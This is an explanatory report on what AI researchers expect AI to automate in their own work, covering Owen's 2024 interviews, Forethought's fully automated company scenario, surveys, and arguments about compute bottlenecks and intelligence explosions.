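# Which research tasks AI researchers expect AI to automate: interviews, surveys and forecasts

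## What AI researchers do, and why it matters which parts AI takes over

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes artificial intelligence systems more capable, from choosing a question to interpreting the results. AI systems now do a good deal of this work themselves. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents (programs built on a language model that act on a computer over many steps) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Since 2016, several groups have asked AI researchers how much of their work AI will take over, in what order and how soon.

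Which parts of AI research AI takes over also matters outside the field. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories feared that AI capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development.

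### A small project from start to finish

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention mechanism compares each token with every other to find which are relevant to each other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 10,000 tokens takes about 100 million comparisons. Suppose a researcher suspects that most of them contribute almost nothing. Earlier papers describe "sparse" attention, which compares each token with only a selected few others. The researcher thinks of a pattern that nobody has tried, in which each token is compared with the 90 nearest tokens and ten distant ones. At 100 comparisons per token, the same text would take one million.

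The researcher then decides which existing model to modify, how much retraining to allow, which test scores to compare, and how large a loss of accuracy would rule out the idea. The first version of the code scores suspiciously well, and an afternoon of debugging shows that the new pattern exposes the token the model has to predict. With that fixed, the sparse version runs slower than the original, because the chips handle large regular blocks of numbers better than scattered ones, so the researcher has to reorganise the calculation. The training run takes two days, during which the researcher occasionally checks the logs in case something has crashed. The final scores have barely changed on short questions but are much worse wherever the answer depends on a detail thousands of tokens back. The pattern may be at fault, or two days of retraining may have been too short. To find out, the researcher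 needs a new hypothesis and another run.

The project is invented, but its outline follows the way researchers describe their work. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who described research as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. The loop covered six areas of task and contained smaller loops whenever a bug or an odd number appeared. Owen also showed them a sample test for AI agents that is almost the same as the invented project. The agent has to replace a model's attention with sparse attention in existing code, retrain the model and measure its performance. Somebody has already picked the idea before the test begins, so an agent could pass without being able to choose a good one.

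The two sides of that boundary are execution and ideation. Execution means carrying out a chosen idea by writing code, debugging, and running and monitoring experiments. Ideation means deciding what to try by forming hypotheses, planning and choosing a direction. Most of Owen's interviewees called planning extremely important, but their accounts suggest that they set aside little time for it and spend far more on engineering and debugging. Research taste is skill at telling in advance which ideas and experiments are worth the effort. The researcher above would need it if, for example, they thought of fifty sparse patterns but had only enough chips to test three.

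The boundary is blurry in practice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results, while research engineers write code, fix bugs and monitor runs. But when the report maps Owen's categories onto the two jobs, it assigns "analyzing results" to engineers and "designing experiments", which for Owen includes coding and debugging, to scientists. A forecast that AI will soon "design experiments" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on whose list the respondent had in mind.

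### Tasks, occupations and degrees of automation

Economists who study automation mostly treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A new technology usually takes over some of them and leaves the rest to people, often in altered form. The US government's O\*NET database describes occupations task by task, and Ho, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, proposes tracking the automation of AI research with something similar. An answer to "When will AI replace AI researchers?" leaves out this detail, because it gives only the date when AI takes over the last task.

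The wording of a question affects researchers' forecasts more than it logically should. In 2023, AI Impacts, a group that runs large surveys of AI researchers, asked when machines would outperform people at every task and when every occupation would become fully automatable. Korzekwa and co-authors report median answers that are decades apart, even though it is hard to see which occupation could remain impossible to automate for long once machines can do every task.

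Tasks also differ in how much of the work AI does. With assistance, AI helps a person work faster. For example, a tool suggests the next lines of the attention code, and the researcher accepts or corrects them. With full automation, AI does the task with no person working on it. The researcher might describe the sparse pattern in a paragraph and find a table of scores the next morning. Owen's review of the economic literature adds deskilling, where the task still needs a person but a less expert one, such as a student who can get the fast version running without knowing anything about chips. If AI's output is unreliable, what looks like full automation may only be assistance, because somebody has to check the work, and checking may take as long as doing it.

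The size of a task also matters, since a task can be anything from writing one function to completing a whole project. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. At the large end, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates the idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. One of the system's manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions, so the result shows that AI can complete the cycle but is weak evidence of how good the ideas were. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) still named end-to-end research projects as an obvious gap, based on a test of whether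 AI could discover a technique as good as one from a recent human paper.

### Why the order matters

Automating AI research attracts interest because it could create a feedback loop. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI, each round faster than the last. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. They concentrate on software because an improved AI system can go back to work on research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

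They define the explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave their interviewees a stricter definition, under which the process eventually sustains itself without human intervention. Somebody could reasonably expect the acceleration but doubt that it would ever continue without people.

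How much the loop speeds up depends on which tasks people keep. Suppose the attention project takes 20 working days: two for the question and the plan, ten for coding and debugging, six for waiting on training runs and two for interpreting the scores. (The figures are made up, to show the arithmetic.) If AI did the coding and debugging instantly, ten days would remain, a project speed-up of 2. If AI took the question, the plan and the interpretation instead, 16 days would remain, a speed-up of only 1.25. Computer scientists know the rule as Amdahl's law. When a fraction *p* of the time goes *s* times faster, the whole goes

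1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster, which stays below 1/(1 − *p*) however large *s* becomes. Even if AI did everything that people do in this project, and did it in no time, the six days of waiting would cap the speed-up at about 3.3.

This calculation treats every day as equal, so it understates the value of ideation. If one idea in ten works and each needs a training run, a success takes ten runs on average, but only five for a researcher whose ideas work one time in five. Better taste in choosing ideas saves both labour and time spent waiting for runs, while faster coding saves only labour. An AI that took over only execution would speed researchers up at first, but they would then have to wait for chips. An AI with excellent taste might get more successes from the same chips.

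AI researchers often have to wait for compute, the computing power used to train AI models and run experiments on them. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. Running the AI researchers would take chips that their experiments also need. Better algorithms ease the shortage somewhat. Researchers express the gain in terms of effective compute, the amount of compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for training doubles effective compute on the same chips.

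Besides compute and data, Chan and colleagues list three other factors that could slow the loop: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take time, especially training a frontier model, which can last three months or more. They judge that the loop could overcome these obstacles, but describe their evidence as preliminary and mixed.

Toner and colleagues found that people at their workshop misunderstood each other because they pictured automation in different ways. In the first, AI takes over an ever larger share of the work and removes one bottleneck after another. In the second, AI's share grows just as much, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, and capabilities level off. In the third, a few tasks that are hard to automate limit the speed of the whole field, as in Amdahl's law. In the fourth, which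 they call the expanding pie, progress may be very rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) raise the concern about bottlenecks for science in general, where gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress while other essential tasks stay slow.

A fast-takeoff model quantifies the first of these pictures. It uses equations to relate research labour and compute to the rate at which AI improves, and in it automated AI research compresses years of progress into months or less. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cited such predictions as its reason for running a forecasting study. The modeller has to assume how many research tasks AI can do and how much the remaining ones slow progress, and researchers who do those tasks every day should know something about both.

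### Four ways of asking

Expert elicitation means collecting judgements or probabilities from knowledgeable people by a set procedure. In an open interview, a researcher can explain why debugging looks easier to automate than planning, and the interviewer can ask what "planning" means. But the sample is usually small and rather accidental. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed, ten of whom came through professional contacts or the recommendations of earlier participants. Interviews with such a group can show which arguments researchers make, but a count like "17 of 25" is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. Interviewers can also fix the scenario in advance. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers imagined an AI company in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, had replaced each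 employee, giving 900 times the mental labour. This scenario helps identify what would hold research back after automation, but not when automation might come.

A mass questionnaire has the opposite strengths. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15 per cent of those it reached took part. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* says reduces the number of answers to each question without biasing them. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a forecasting study on a related topic, reports that the main timeline forecast is based on answers from 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents. People most often skipped the question about how many years it would take to automate the occupation of AI researcher, though 90 per cent of those who saw it answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*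 (2026), a review of the field, warns that optimists about AI may be over-represented in expert surveys and that different wordings produce substantially different results. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

Probability forecasts have the great advantage that people can later check them against what happened. The panels often include superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts but are usually not AI specialists. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers one such round, with questions about scores on hard programming problems and the hiring of junior staff. But checkable questions often cover only a proxy, such as a programming score, rather than the share of AI research that AI does.

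In staff surveys, people inside AI companies report on the present, such as how much more they get done with AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends these surveys as one of the more straightforward measures a company could track. Employees see AI systems before the public does, but they may misjudge their own productivity, and outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish.

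The table lists the main studies of people's expectations for the future. All the participants answered before 2026, so they had not yet worked with the AI systems of late 2026.

| Study | Date | Who answered | What they were asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first round | 2016 | 259 on the main timeline question | When will AI outperform people at all tasks? When could it do each of several occupations? |
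| AI Impacts, second round | 2022 | 738 | Almost the same questions |
| AI Impacts, third round | October 2023 | 2,778 | Almost the same questions, with some additions |
| Owen | Published August 2024 | 8 | What does your work consist of, and what will AI automate in the next five years? |
| Forethought | Published March 2025 | 5 | If AI did all the research, with 900 times the mental labour, how much faster would progress go? |
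| Toner and colleagues | July 2025 | Workshop guests from AI companies, government, academia and civil society | How far could automation go, and which signs would reveal it? |
| METR | Published August 2025 | A pilot panel | How would automated AI research affect the pace of AI progress? |
| Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | 25 | Will AI automate AI research, by what path, and with what risks? |
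| Forecasting Research Institute | November and December 2025 | A panel of experts and superforecasters, and members of the public | What values will programming scores, junior hiring, company valuations and data-centre capacity reach? |

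## Interviews about daily work and the next five years

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do everything that AI researchers do range from a few years to centuries. Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, interviewed eight people to find out whether researchers disagree about which tasks are hard or only about how soon AI will manage them. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, paid for the study, which appeared in August 2024. The interviewees agreed fairly well about which tasks are hard but disagreed widely about how soon AI will manage them. They also disagreed about how much it would help if AI took over only the easier tasks.

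### Who took part and what they were asked

Each interview lasted an hour. Owen first asked participants to describe a typical working day. He then asked whether any tasks in their own work were particularly suited or unsuited to AI automation in the next five years, why, and what effects automating them would have. He showed them two sample tests for AI agents after these questions. This order was sensible because both tests are about engineering, and seeing them first could have steered the forecasts towards it. But the plan allowed only 10 to 20 minutes for the forecasts, and because participants answered for their own work, differences between their forecasts may reflect differences between their jobs.

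He found people through recent machine learning papers, professional contacts or referrals, and invited them directly. He required publications at leading conferences or similar experience, and focused on people who had devised new architectures or algorithms, improved models after their initial training, or worked on large models. Four of the eight had helped develop large language models at frontier labs or in leading open-source efforts, three working mainly on training and one on evaluation. The other four studied improvements after training, architectures and algorithms, or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Three of the eight were at large industrial labs or had recently left one, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Two described their jobs as mostly management.

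Owen used thematic analysis. He looked for recurring themes in the answers to each question, labelled each participant's answers by theme, and went through the material again to include replies to follow-up questions. The study's counts come from these labels, so a count of four for an obstacle means that four people brought it up, and the other four may never have considered it. He doesn't report having a second person check the labels, which would have helped with the more interpretive ones, such as "somewhat optimistic".

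### What the work consists of

Participants described planning at two levels. High-level planning means choosing a direction by deciding what the important problem is and where there is room for progress. Detailed planning turns that direction into experiments. One participant described setting up each experiment to have two possible outcomes, each favouring a different hypothesis. In existing research groups, a senior adviser often chooses the direction and a junior colleague plans the experiments, so people already hand over work between the two levels.

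Engineering comes next. Participants tend to start with a very simple prototype, or first working version of an idea, and add complexity gradually. Performance engineering improves code that already works, for example by timing it and rewriting the slow part. Debugging interrupts both kinds of work. One participant expected to need about five rounds of it for a fairly complex training method. Another, trying to find out why a model would not load correctly, described running it on a single machine, comparing its behaviour with a known result, then adding the complications back one at a time until something broke.

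Participants who work at small scale said little about running experiments, but for two others it was a large job. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs and studied the scheduling software's documentation to submit them. The other launched batches of experiments and then had to make sure that none stopped because a machine in the cluster had failed. When the results come in, a researcher might go through a model's wrong answers and discover that most share a cause.

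Six participants also talked about communication, mostly informal conversation within a project, and seven talked about reading other people's work. Owen divided the other four areas into eight tasks and rated how easily AI could take over each one, but he did not rate communication or reading.

| Task | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder to automate | Requires deep reasoning and new ideas |
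| Detailed planning | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Prototype engineering | Easier to automate | Coding assistants will probably keep improving, and the work takes a lot of time |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | Existing AI had made no clear progress, and opinions differed on its reasoning and reliability |
| Debugging | Easier to automate | Fixing even simple or familiar errors is useful, and a fix is easier to verify |
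| Organising training across many machines | Unclear | Training data lack many of the details, though this may not be a serious obstacle |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier to automate | Often repetitive, though it may demand high reliability |
| Analysing results | Harder to automate | Requires deep reasoning about new situations, and high reliability |

Owen assigned the ratings to summarise the conversations, and the interviewees did not fill in a scale. The two ratings for running experiments are based largely on the two interviewees who do a lot of that work. Some of the reasons also confuse how useful automating a task would be with how easy it would be. For example, prototype engineering takes a lot of time, which is a reason to want AI to do it but does not make it easier for AI. The reason for debugging is more convincing. After fixing a bug, people can usually run the program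 and see whether the error has gone, whereas no comparable check exists for an interpretation of surprising results.

The tasks are also broad. Ho's later list, which Owen commented on, splits AI research into more than sixty tasks. Even so, the ratings roughly match how one frontier lab came to use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the use of agents to monitor runs grew notably between January and August 2026, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output.

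### Few hours for ideas, many for engineering

Six of the eight participants stressed that planning was important, even though it seemed to take them little time. One pointed out that choosing an unimportant topic dooms a project from the start. For most participants, slow engineering and debugging work was the core of the job. More senior participants did less of it because they had moved towards managing the people who do it.

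Owen inferred this from people's descriptions and did not measure it. He notes that planning is hard to time because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments. Someone who gets an idea while fixing a bug would probably count the time as debugging. Researchers may therefore spend more time on ideation than their accounts suggest, and some of the work they count as engineering may be harder to automate than it looks. Owen suggests recording researchers' screens to find out.

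If the description is roughly right, engineering dominated the forecasts because participants thought AI was most capable at it and because it takes up most of their time. Only two participants singled out any other kind of work as promising, and both named data generation and curation.

### Three outlooks

Owen sorted the participants into three groups by what they expected over the next five years, to about August 2029. Most participants stressed that they had low confidence in their predictions and were describing only the most likely scenario.

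Two participants were pessimistic, expecting AI to help with the easier parts of software engineering but do little for research. One argued that research, mathematics and first-rate software engineering all require extracting a simple truth from messy data, and that this is far removed from predicting the next token, which is how language models learn.

Four interviewees were somewhat optimistic. They expected AI assistance to improve steadily, with tools such as a better coding assistant or one that checks code for common mistakes, but thought AI would fully automate few tasks. One said that coding takes up so much of people's time that speeding it up would be AI's main effect.

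The remaining two were extremely optimistic and predicted that within five years a researcher would describe an experiment in ordinary language and an agent would write the code and run it. One imagined a single large model that manages the codebase, runs the experiments and perhaps also oversees the next training run. Based on how these two described their time, such agents could do at least half of their current work.

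The study's best-known figure comes from a pessimistic participant, who put the gain in productivity at 20 to 50 per cent at most and called even that optimistic. With that gain, a project without other delays would run 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. The estimate covered only AI that assists researchers. The participant said the real question was when AI would start to replace researchers' labour instead of complementing it, and allowed that agents able to do so might speed up research suddenly and substantially.

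### What stands in the way

Participants named five obstacles. Reliability and open-ended planning came up most often, with four people each.

An unreliable agent's failures are hard to interpret. If a researcher asks it to try a method from a paper and it reports that the method failed, the researcher has to inspect the work to find out whether the method is useless or the agent made a mistake. One participant had already found that AI-written code caused errors that took time to fix. A human engineer could at least explain what each part was for, but the AI's explanations had less to do with any original intention.

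Open-ended planning is the ability to make progress on a goal without instructions for reaching it. The example was a model that scores 75 per cent on a test when the team needs 80. Nothing is broken, so the agent has to decide what to change. Two of the four interviewees who raised this obstacle expected AI to improve substantially within five years, as did two of the four who mentioned reliability.

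Three participants raised long-context reasoning, and one of them expected substantial improvement. AI companies were then advertising models that could take in millions of tokens, enough for a whole codebase. The objection was that a model that can accept a long text can't necessarily use it well.

Two participants mentioned deep reasoning and two mentioned novelty, and none of them predicted a substantial improvement in five years. One participant's example of deep reasoning was designing software for AI chips, where an engineer has to find an abstraction that suits both the mathematics of deep learning and the hardware. GPT-4's reasoning seemed too shallow for this. Novelty is a problem because AI models do worse on tasks unlike anything in their training data, such as developing a new training method for very large models. A task can also be new to a model because nobody has written it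 down. One participant spent much of the working day on faults in large computer clusters, which research papers rarely describe.

Open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty matter mainly for ideation and the analysis of results, so all eight interviewees expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging. Too few interviewees cited each obstacle to rank them, though it is suggestive that the two obstacles nobody expected to shrink much are both among these three.

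Three participants added that agents might need too much compute. A lab might prefer to use its spare chips to run more experiments or train a larger model.

### Writing the code as a way of understanding it

Two participants had an objection that would apply even to a perfectly reliable agent. A researcher who writes an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, and remembers them when the results look odd. The participant Owen calls P8 said that in work nobody has done before, "writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of doing good research. With an agent, the researcher would get the result sooner but might not know how to interpret it, and would have to study the code before forming the next hypothesis. On this view, execution and ideation are not really separate jobs, so AI cannot take over one without damaging the other.

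The objection holds for unfamiliar work, but probably not for research in general. Senior researchers already direct projects whose code they did not write, and two of the eight participants were mainly managers. They can do this partly because the person who wrote the code understands it and can answer questions. Whether AI can replace that person therefore depends less on how well it codes than on how well it explains its choices, and poor explanations were one of the complaints about the AI of 2024. Much of a researcher's code is also routine, such as scripts that submit jobs to a cluster, and few people learn anything from writing it.

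### Two tests and what passing them would mean

In the second part of the interview, Owen presented two tests that other groups were developing for AI agents. He wanted tests that resembled real research work and were too hard for the AI systems of the time, but easier than an unsolved research problem.

The first task, described earlier, is to add sparse attention to an existing model. In the second, the agent has to fix a concurrency error in machine learning code that uses CUDA, the software platform for programming Nvidia's chips. CUDA lets a chip work through several queues of operations, called streams, at the same time. If an operation in one stream uses data that another stream has not finished writing, the result can be wrong, even though each operation is correct by itself.

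Owen asked how much it would matter if agents could implement well-defined experiments on their own, and how much it would matter if they could debug errors on their own. Five of the eight interviewees thought that agents able to implement experiments would significantly accelerate AI research. The same five and one other thought so of agents able to debug.

Their estimates of the time saved differed widely. One participant, who had spent about a month implementing variants of sparse attention, said that an agent of the first kind would automate 60 per cent of the working day. By Amdahl's law, that would make the project at most 2.5 times faster. P8 thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If that means three days out of three months, the project would be about 1.05 times faster. Most participants were reluctant to estimate how much time debugging takes. The one who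 did guessed 70 per cent of coding time, counting everything after the first failure as debugging.

Two people can imagine the same agent and disagree by a factor of ten or more about how many hours it would save, partly because their jobs differ and partly because they have different tasks in mind. The sceptics thought the sparse attention task was too simple and said that real implementation work is more open-ended. One participant asked whether "well-defined" meant that the training data contain similar examples, which would make the ability of little use for new research, or that the agent gets the same documentation as a human colleague, which would make it worth much more.

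Bugs also vary in difficulty. The CUDA test has a clear error that the agent can reproduce. Three participants thought such errors were easier than bugs that produce wrong numbers without raising an error, and P8 considered help with these silent bugs "infinitely more useful". Three others thought help with easy bugs would already be significant, because simple errors also slow people down.

The answers also clarify the three outlooks. The two pessimists were the only ones who doubted that either ability would speed up research much. They could have expected the same progress in AI as their colleagues and still been pessimistic, because they did not think that research depends on this kind of work. The four who were somewhat optimistic believed that agents with these abilities would change their work a great deal, but did not expect to see them within five years. These four should revise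 their forecasts sharply once such agents exist, but the pessimists would have no reason to.

Participants also disagreed about how to detect automation. Five suggested measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools, and three worried that tests of AI agents working independently would not reflect what happens in practice. The two most optimistic participants preferred the agent tests. Owen recommends measuring productivity to track gradual improvements in AI assistance and testing agents to warn of sudden, large-scale automation.

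Participants' most common advice about the tests was to vary the task, so that an agent could not pass just because its training data included that example. One participant proposed splitting the sparse attention task into about fifteen graded steps, because an agent that fails the whole task may still have written the code correctly but chosen poor settings for the training run. Others suggested testing different kinds of work, such as monitoring training runs, building datasets, improving a model's score by any available means, and using small experiments to predict how a large model will behave.

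### How much eight people can show

If a fraction *q* of researchers would raise a certain point, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen interviewees raises it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With eight interviews, a point that half the profession would raise is almost certain to come up (99.6 per cent), but one that a tenth would raise has only a 57 per cent chance. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes a similar pattern in an earlier analysis of 60 real interviews, where the first six contained 70 per cent of all the themes and the first twelve contained 92 per cent. Those interviewees were fairly similar to one another, and *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* warns that more varied groups are likely to need more interviews. Owen's participants ranged from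 graduate students to people who train models at frontier labs. His five obstacles are probably the ones that most researchers would have mentioned in 2024, but he could easily have missed a sixth or seventh.

The counts are much weaker evidence. Even if the eight interviewees had been a random sample, a count of six would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 97 per cent of the profession. The sample was not random, because some interviewees came through professional contacts, and people who agree to spend an hour discussing the automation of their work may take the idea more seriously than colleagues who decline. The study therefore doesn't show that a quarter of AI researchers were extremely optimistic in 2024.

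The order of automation has better support, since all eight expected AI to automate execution before ideation, including those who agreed on little else. Even in a random sample, a unanimous answer from eight people would imply only that roughly 63 per cent or more of the profession agree. But a year later, Field and colleagues interviewed a different group of 25 researchers, and 15 of them also distinguished ideation from execution, often expecting ideation to be harder for AI.

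## Interviews that assume every research task is already automated

Owen's interviewees disagreed about how much faster research would go if AI took over the coding. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers about a case in which AI has taken over every research task. All five worked at leading AI companies or had in the past. The interviews took place in March 2024, five months before Owen's study appeared, and Forethought, a research nonprofit, published them a year later.

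In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each of the company's employees and do all the work, thinking 30 times as fast. The copies have the same skills as the employees and can do anything a person could do with a computer and an internet connection. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate. The copies run on extra chips, so they don't reduce the compute available for experiments, though in a real company they would.

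Each participant picked a past project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how long it would take in the automated company. The interviewer asked what would stop the project from going faster, and whether the extra labour could overcome that obstacle. Participants then estimated how long the automated company would take to make the progress that AI would normally make in 3, 10 and 30 years.

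### How much faster

Some participants chose other horizons. The figures in brackets are the resulting speed-ups of AI progress as a whole.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Other horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 years (1.5) | 4 to 5 years (2 to 2.5) | 30 years in 10 (3) |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | – | – | 5 years in 18 months (3.3) |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | – | – | 60 years in 3 (20) |
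| 4 | 10 | 0.3 years (10) | 3 to 4 years (2.5 to 3.3) | – |
| 5 | No estimate | 1 year (3) | 1 to 2 years (5 to 10) | – |

Forethought summarises the answers as a pace of progress 2 to 20 times faster than today's, but the lowest answer is 1.5, and the 20 comes from one person who was thinking about 60 years of progress. Over the shortest period each person considered, the speed-ups are 1.5, 3, 3.3, 10 and 20. So three of the five thought that 900 times as much mental labour would make progress at most 3.3 times faster. All five stressed how uncertain they were.

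Three participants answered for more than one horizon, and they disagreed about whether progress would speed up or slow down after the start. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take less than four months, but the next seven years' worth to take about three years, a speed-up of only 2 to 2.6 times. Researcher 1 expected the speed-up to grow, from 1.5 times for the first three years' worth to 3 or 4 times for the last twenty. Researcher 5 also expected it to grow, but those estimates can't be very exact, because the faster one implies that the company would make three years of progress in one year and the next seven in no time at all.

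Forethought reports participants' reasons for both patterns without attributing them to named individuals. One participant thought the company would quickly use up the readily available advances, after which better algorithms would bring diminishing returns unless compute grew to match. Another expected a paradigm change within three to ten years, comparable to the invention of the transformer (the attention-based design behind today's language models). Such a change would require a lot of exploratory work, which abundant labour could speed up considerably.

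The speed-up in this scenario could also shrink because compute would have less time to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that developers have increased training compute four- or fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, compute grows about a million-fold during a normal decade of progress. A company that made the same progress in three and a half years would have only a 128-fold increase, so better algorithms would have to make up the remaining factor of about 8,000. The two participants who expected the speed-up to grow must have either thought that new ideas would outweigh this shortfall or not considered it.

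### Waiting for experiments to run

Most participants said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. The interviewer hadn't suggested this answer, since the questions about bottlenecks were open and the script covered ways of saving compute only if the participant had already mentioned compute. One participant said that researchers already have a backlog of jobs waiting to run, so an enormous speed-up was unlikely. Another listed many things that could still improve, including architectures, training data and optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), but said that testing any of them would take compute.

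The available evidence on the labs' spending fits this account. Cunningham and co-authors cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, and 90 per cent into experiments. They also say that a shortage of compute for experiments, among other inputs, could hold back better algorithms.

With a fixed number of chips, the company can finish one experiment sooner only by taking chips from another. It therefore has to learn more from each chip, most obviously by running smaller experiments. Participants pointed out that researchers already do this. Writing the code is usually the bottleneck in a small experiment, so a company with unlimited programmers could test many more ideas with few chips. Large experiments would gain less, because researchers remove most of the bugs at small scale before they start a large run.

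### Methods that work only at large scale

Small experiments are of limited use if their results don't carry over to large models. One participant gave the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. These networks may fail at small scale but work with more compute. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on the small models might have dropped it. The participant thought researchers could partly avoid the problem by looking for the smallest scale that is still informative.

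Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much the problem matters. They compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they put the advantage of even an early transformer at about 350-fold. Most of the other improvements they tested helped equally at every scale, but each saved less than half of the compute. They estimate that two changes whose benefits grow with scale produced 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured logarithmically.

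A company that judges ideas by a single small test may therefore overlook the most valuable one, because it may look like just another modest improvement. But Gundlach and colleagues predicted the large-scale advantage by training small models of several sizes and extrapolating the trend. None of the transformers in the scaling experiments had more than 29 million parameters. If that extrapolation is sound, large numbers of careful automated researchers could test new ideas the same way. They would still miss a method that does worse than its rivals at every size they have enough compute to test.

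Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used changes in the ratio of compute to staff, as compute became cheaper relative to wages, to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for research to keep accelerating, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually holds research back. They estimated it at 2.58 when they counted raw compute and −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

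So the data show the same disagreement as the interviews and are too poor to settle it. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also assumed that every lab always uses a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. The two figures may define research differently. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were constant, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

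Davidson, one of the three interviewers, argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential to algorithmic progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This argument is good if the measured progress came from a steady supply of new ideas, but Gundlach and colleagues' results allow for another explanation, in which a few old ideas kept looking better because developers applied them at ever larger scale.

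### Other ways to save compute

The interviewer also asked about three other possible gains: experiments without bugs, better experimental design, and better allocation of staff and chips. In the table, the first three columns of gains are speed-ups of the experimental part of a project, while the numbers for allocation apply to the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller scale where possible | Better allocation |
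|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs | About the same as removing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively speeds things up" | Matters little |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

Part of the spread in answers comes from how participants interpreted "bug". Some counted only coding errors, but a broader definition could include running a flawless experiment and then realising that the question was misguided. One participant thought that avoiding those mistakes would make research much more efficient, but doing so takes good ideation, and perfect code would not help.

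Participants were similarly divided on experiment design. One thought that choosing the best experiments "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", because noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so a company that found more of them would gain a lot. Automated researchers could also watch every run constantly and stop it as soon as the outcome was clear, freeing the chips for the next one.

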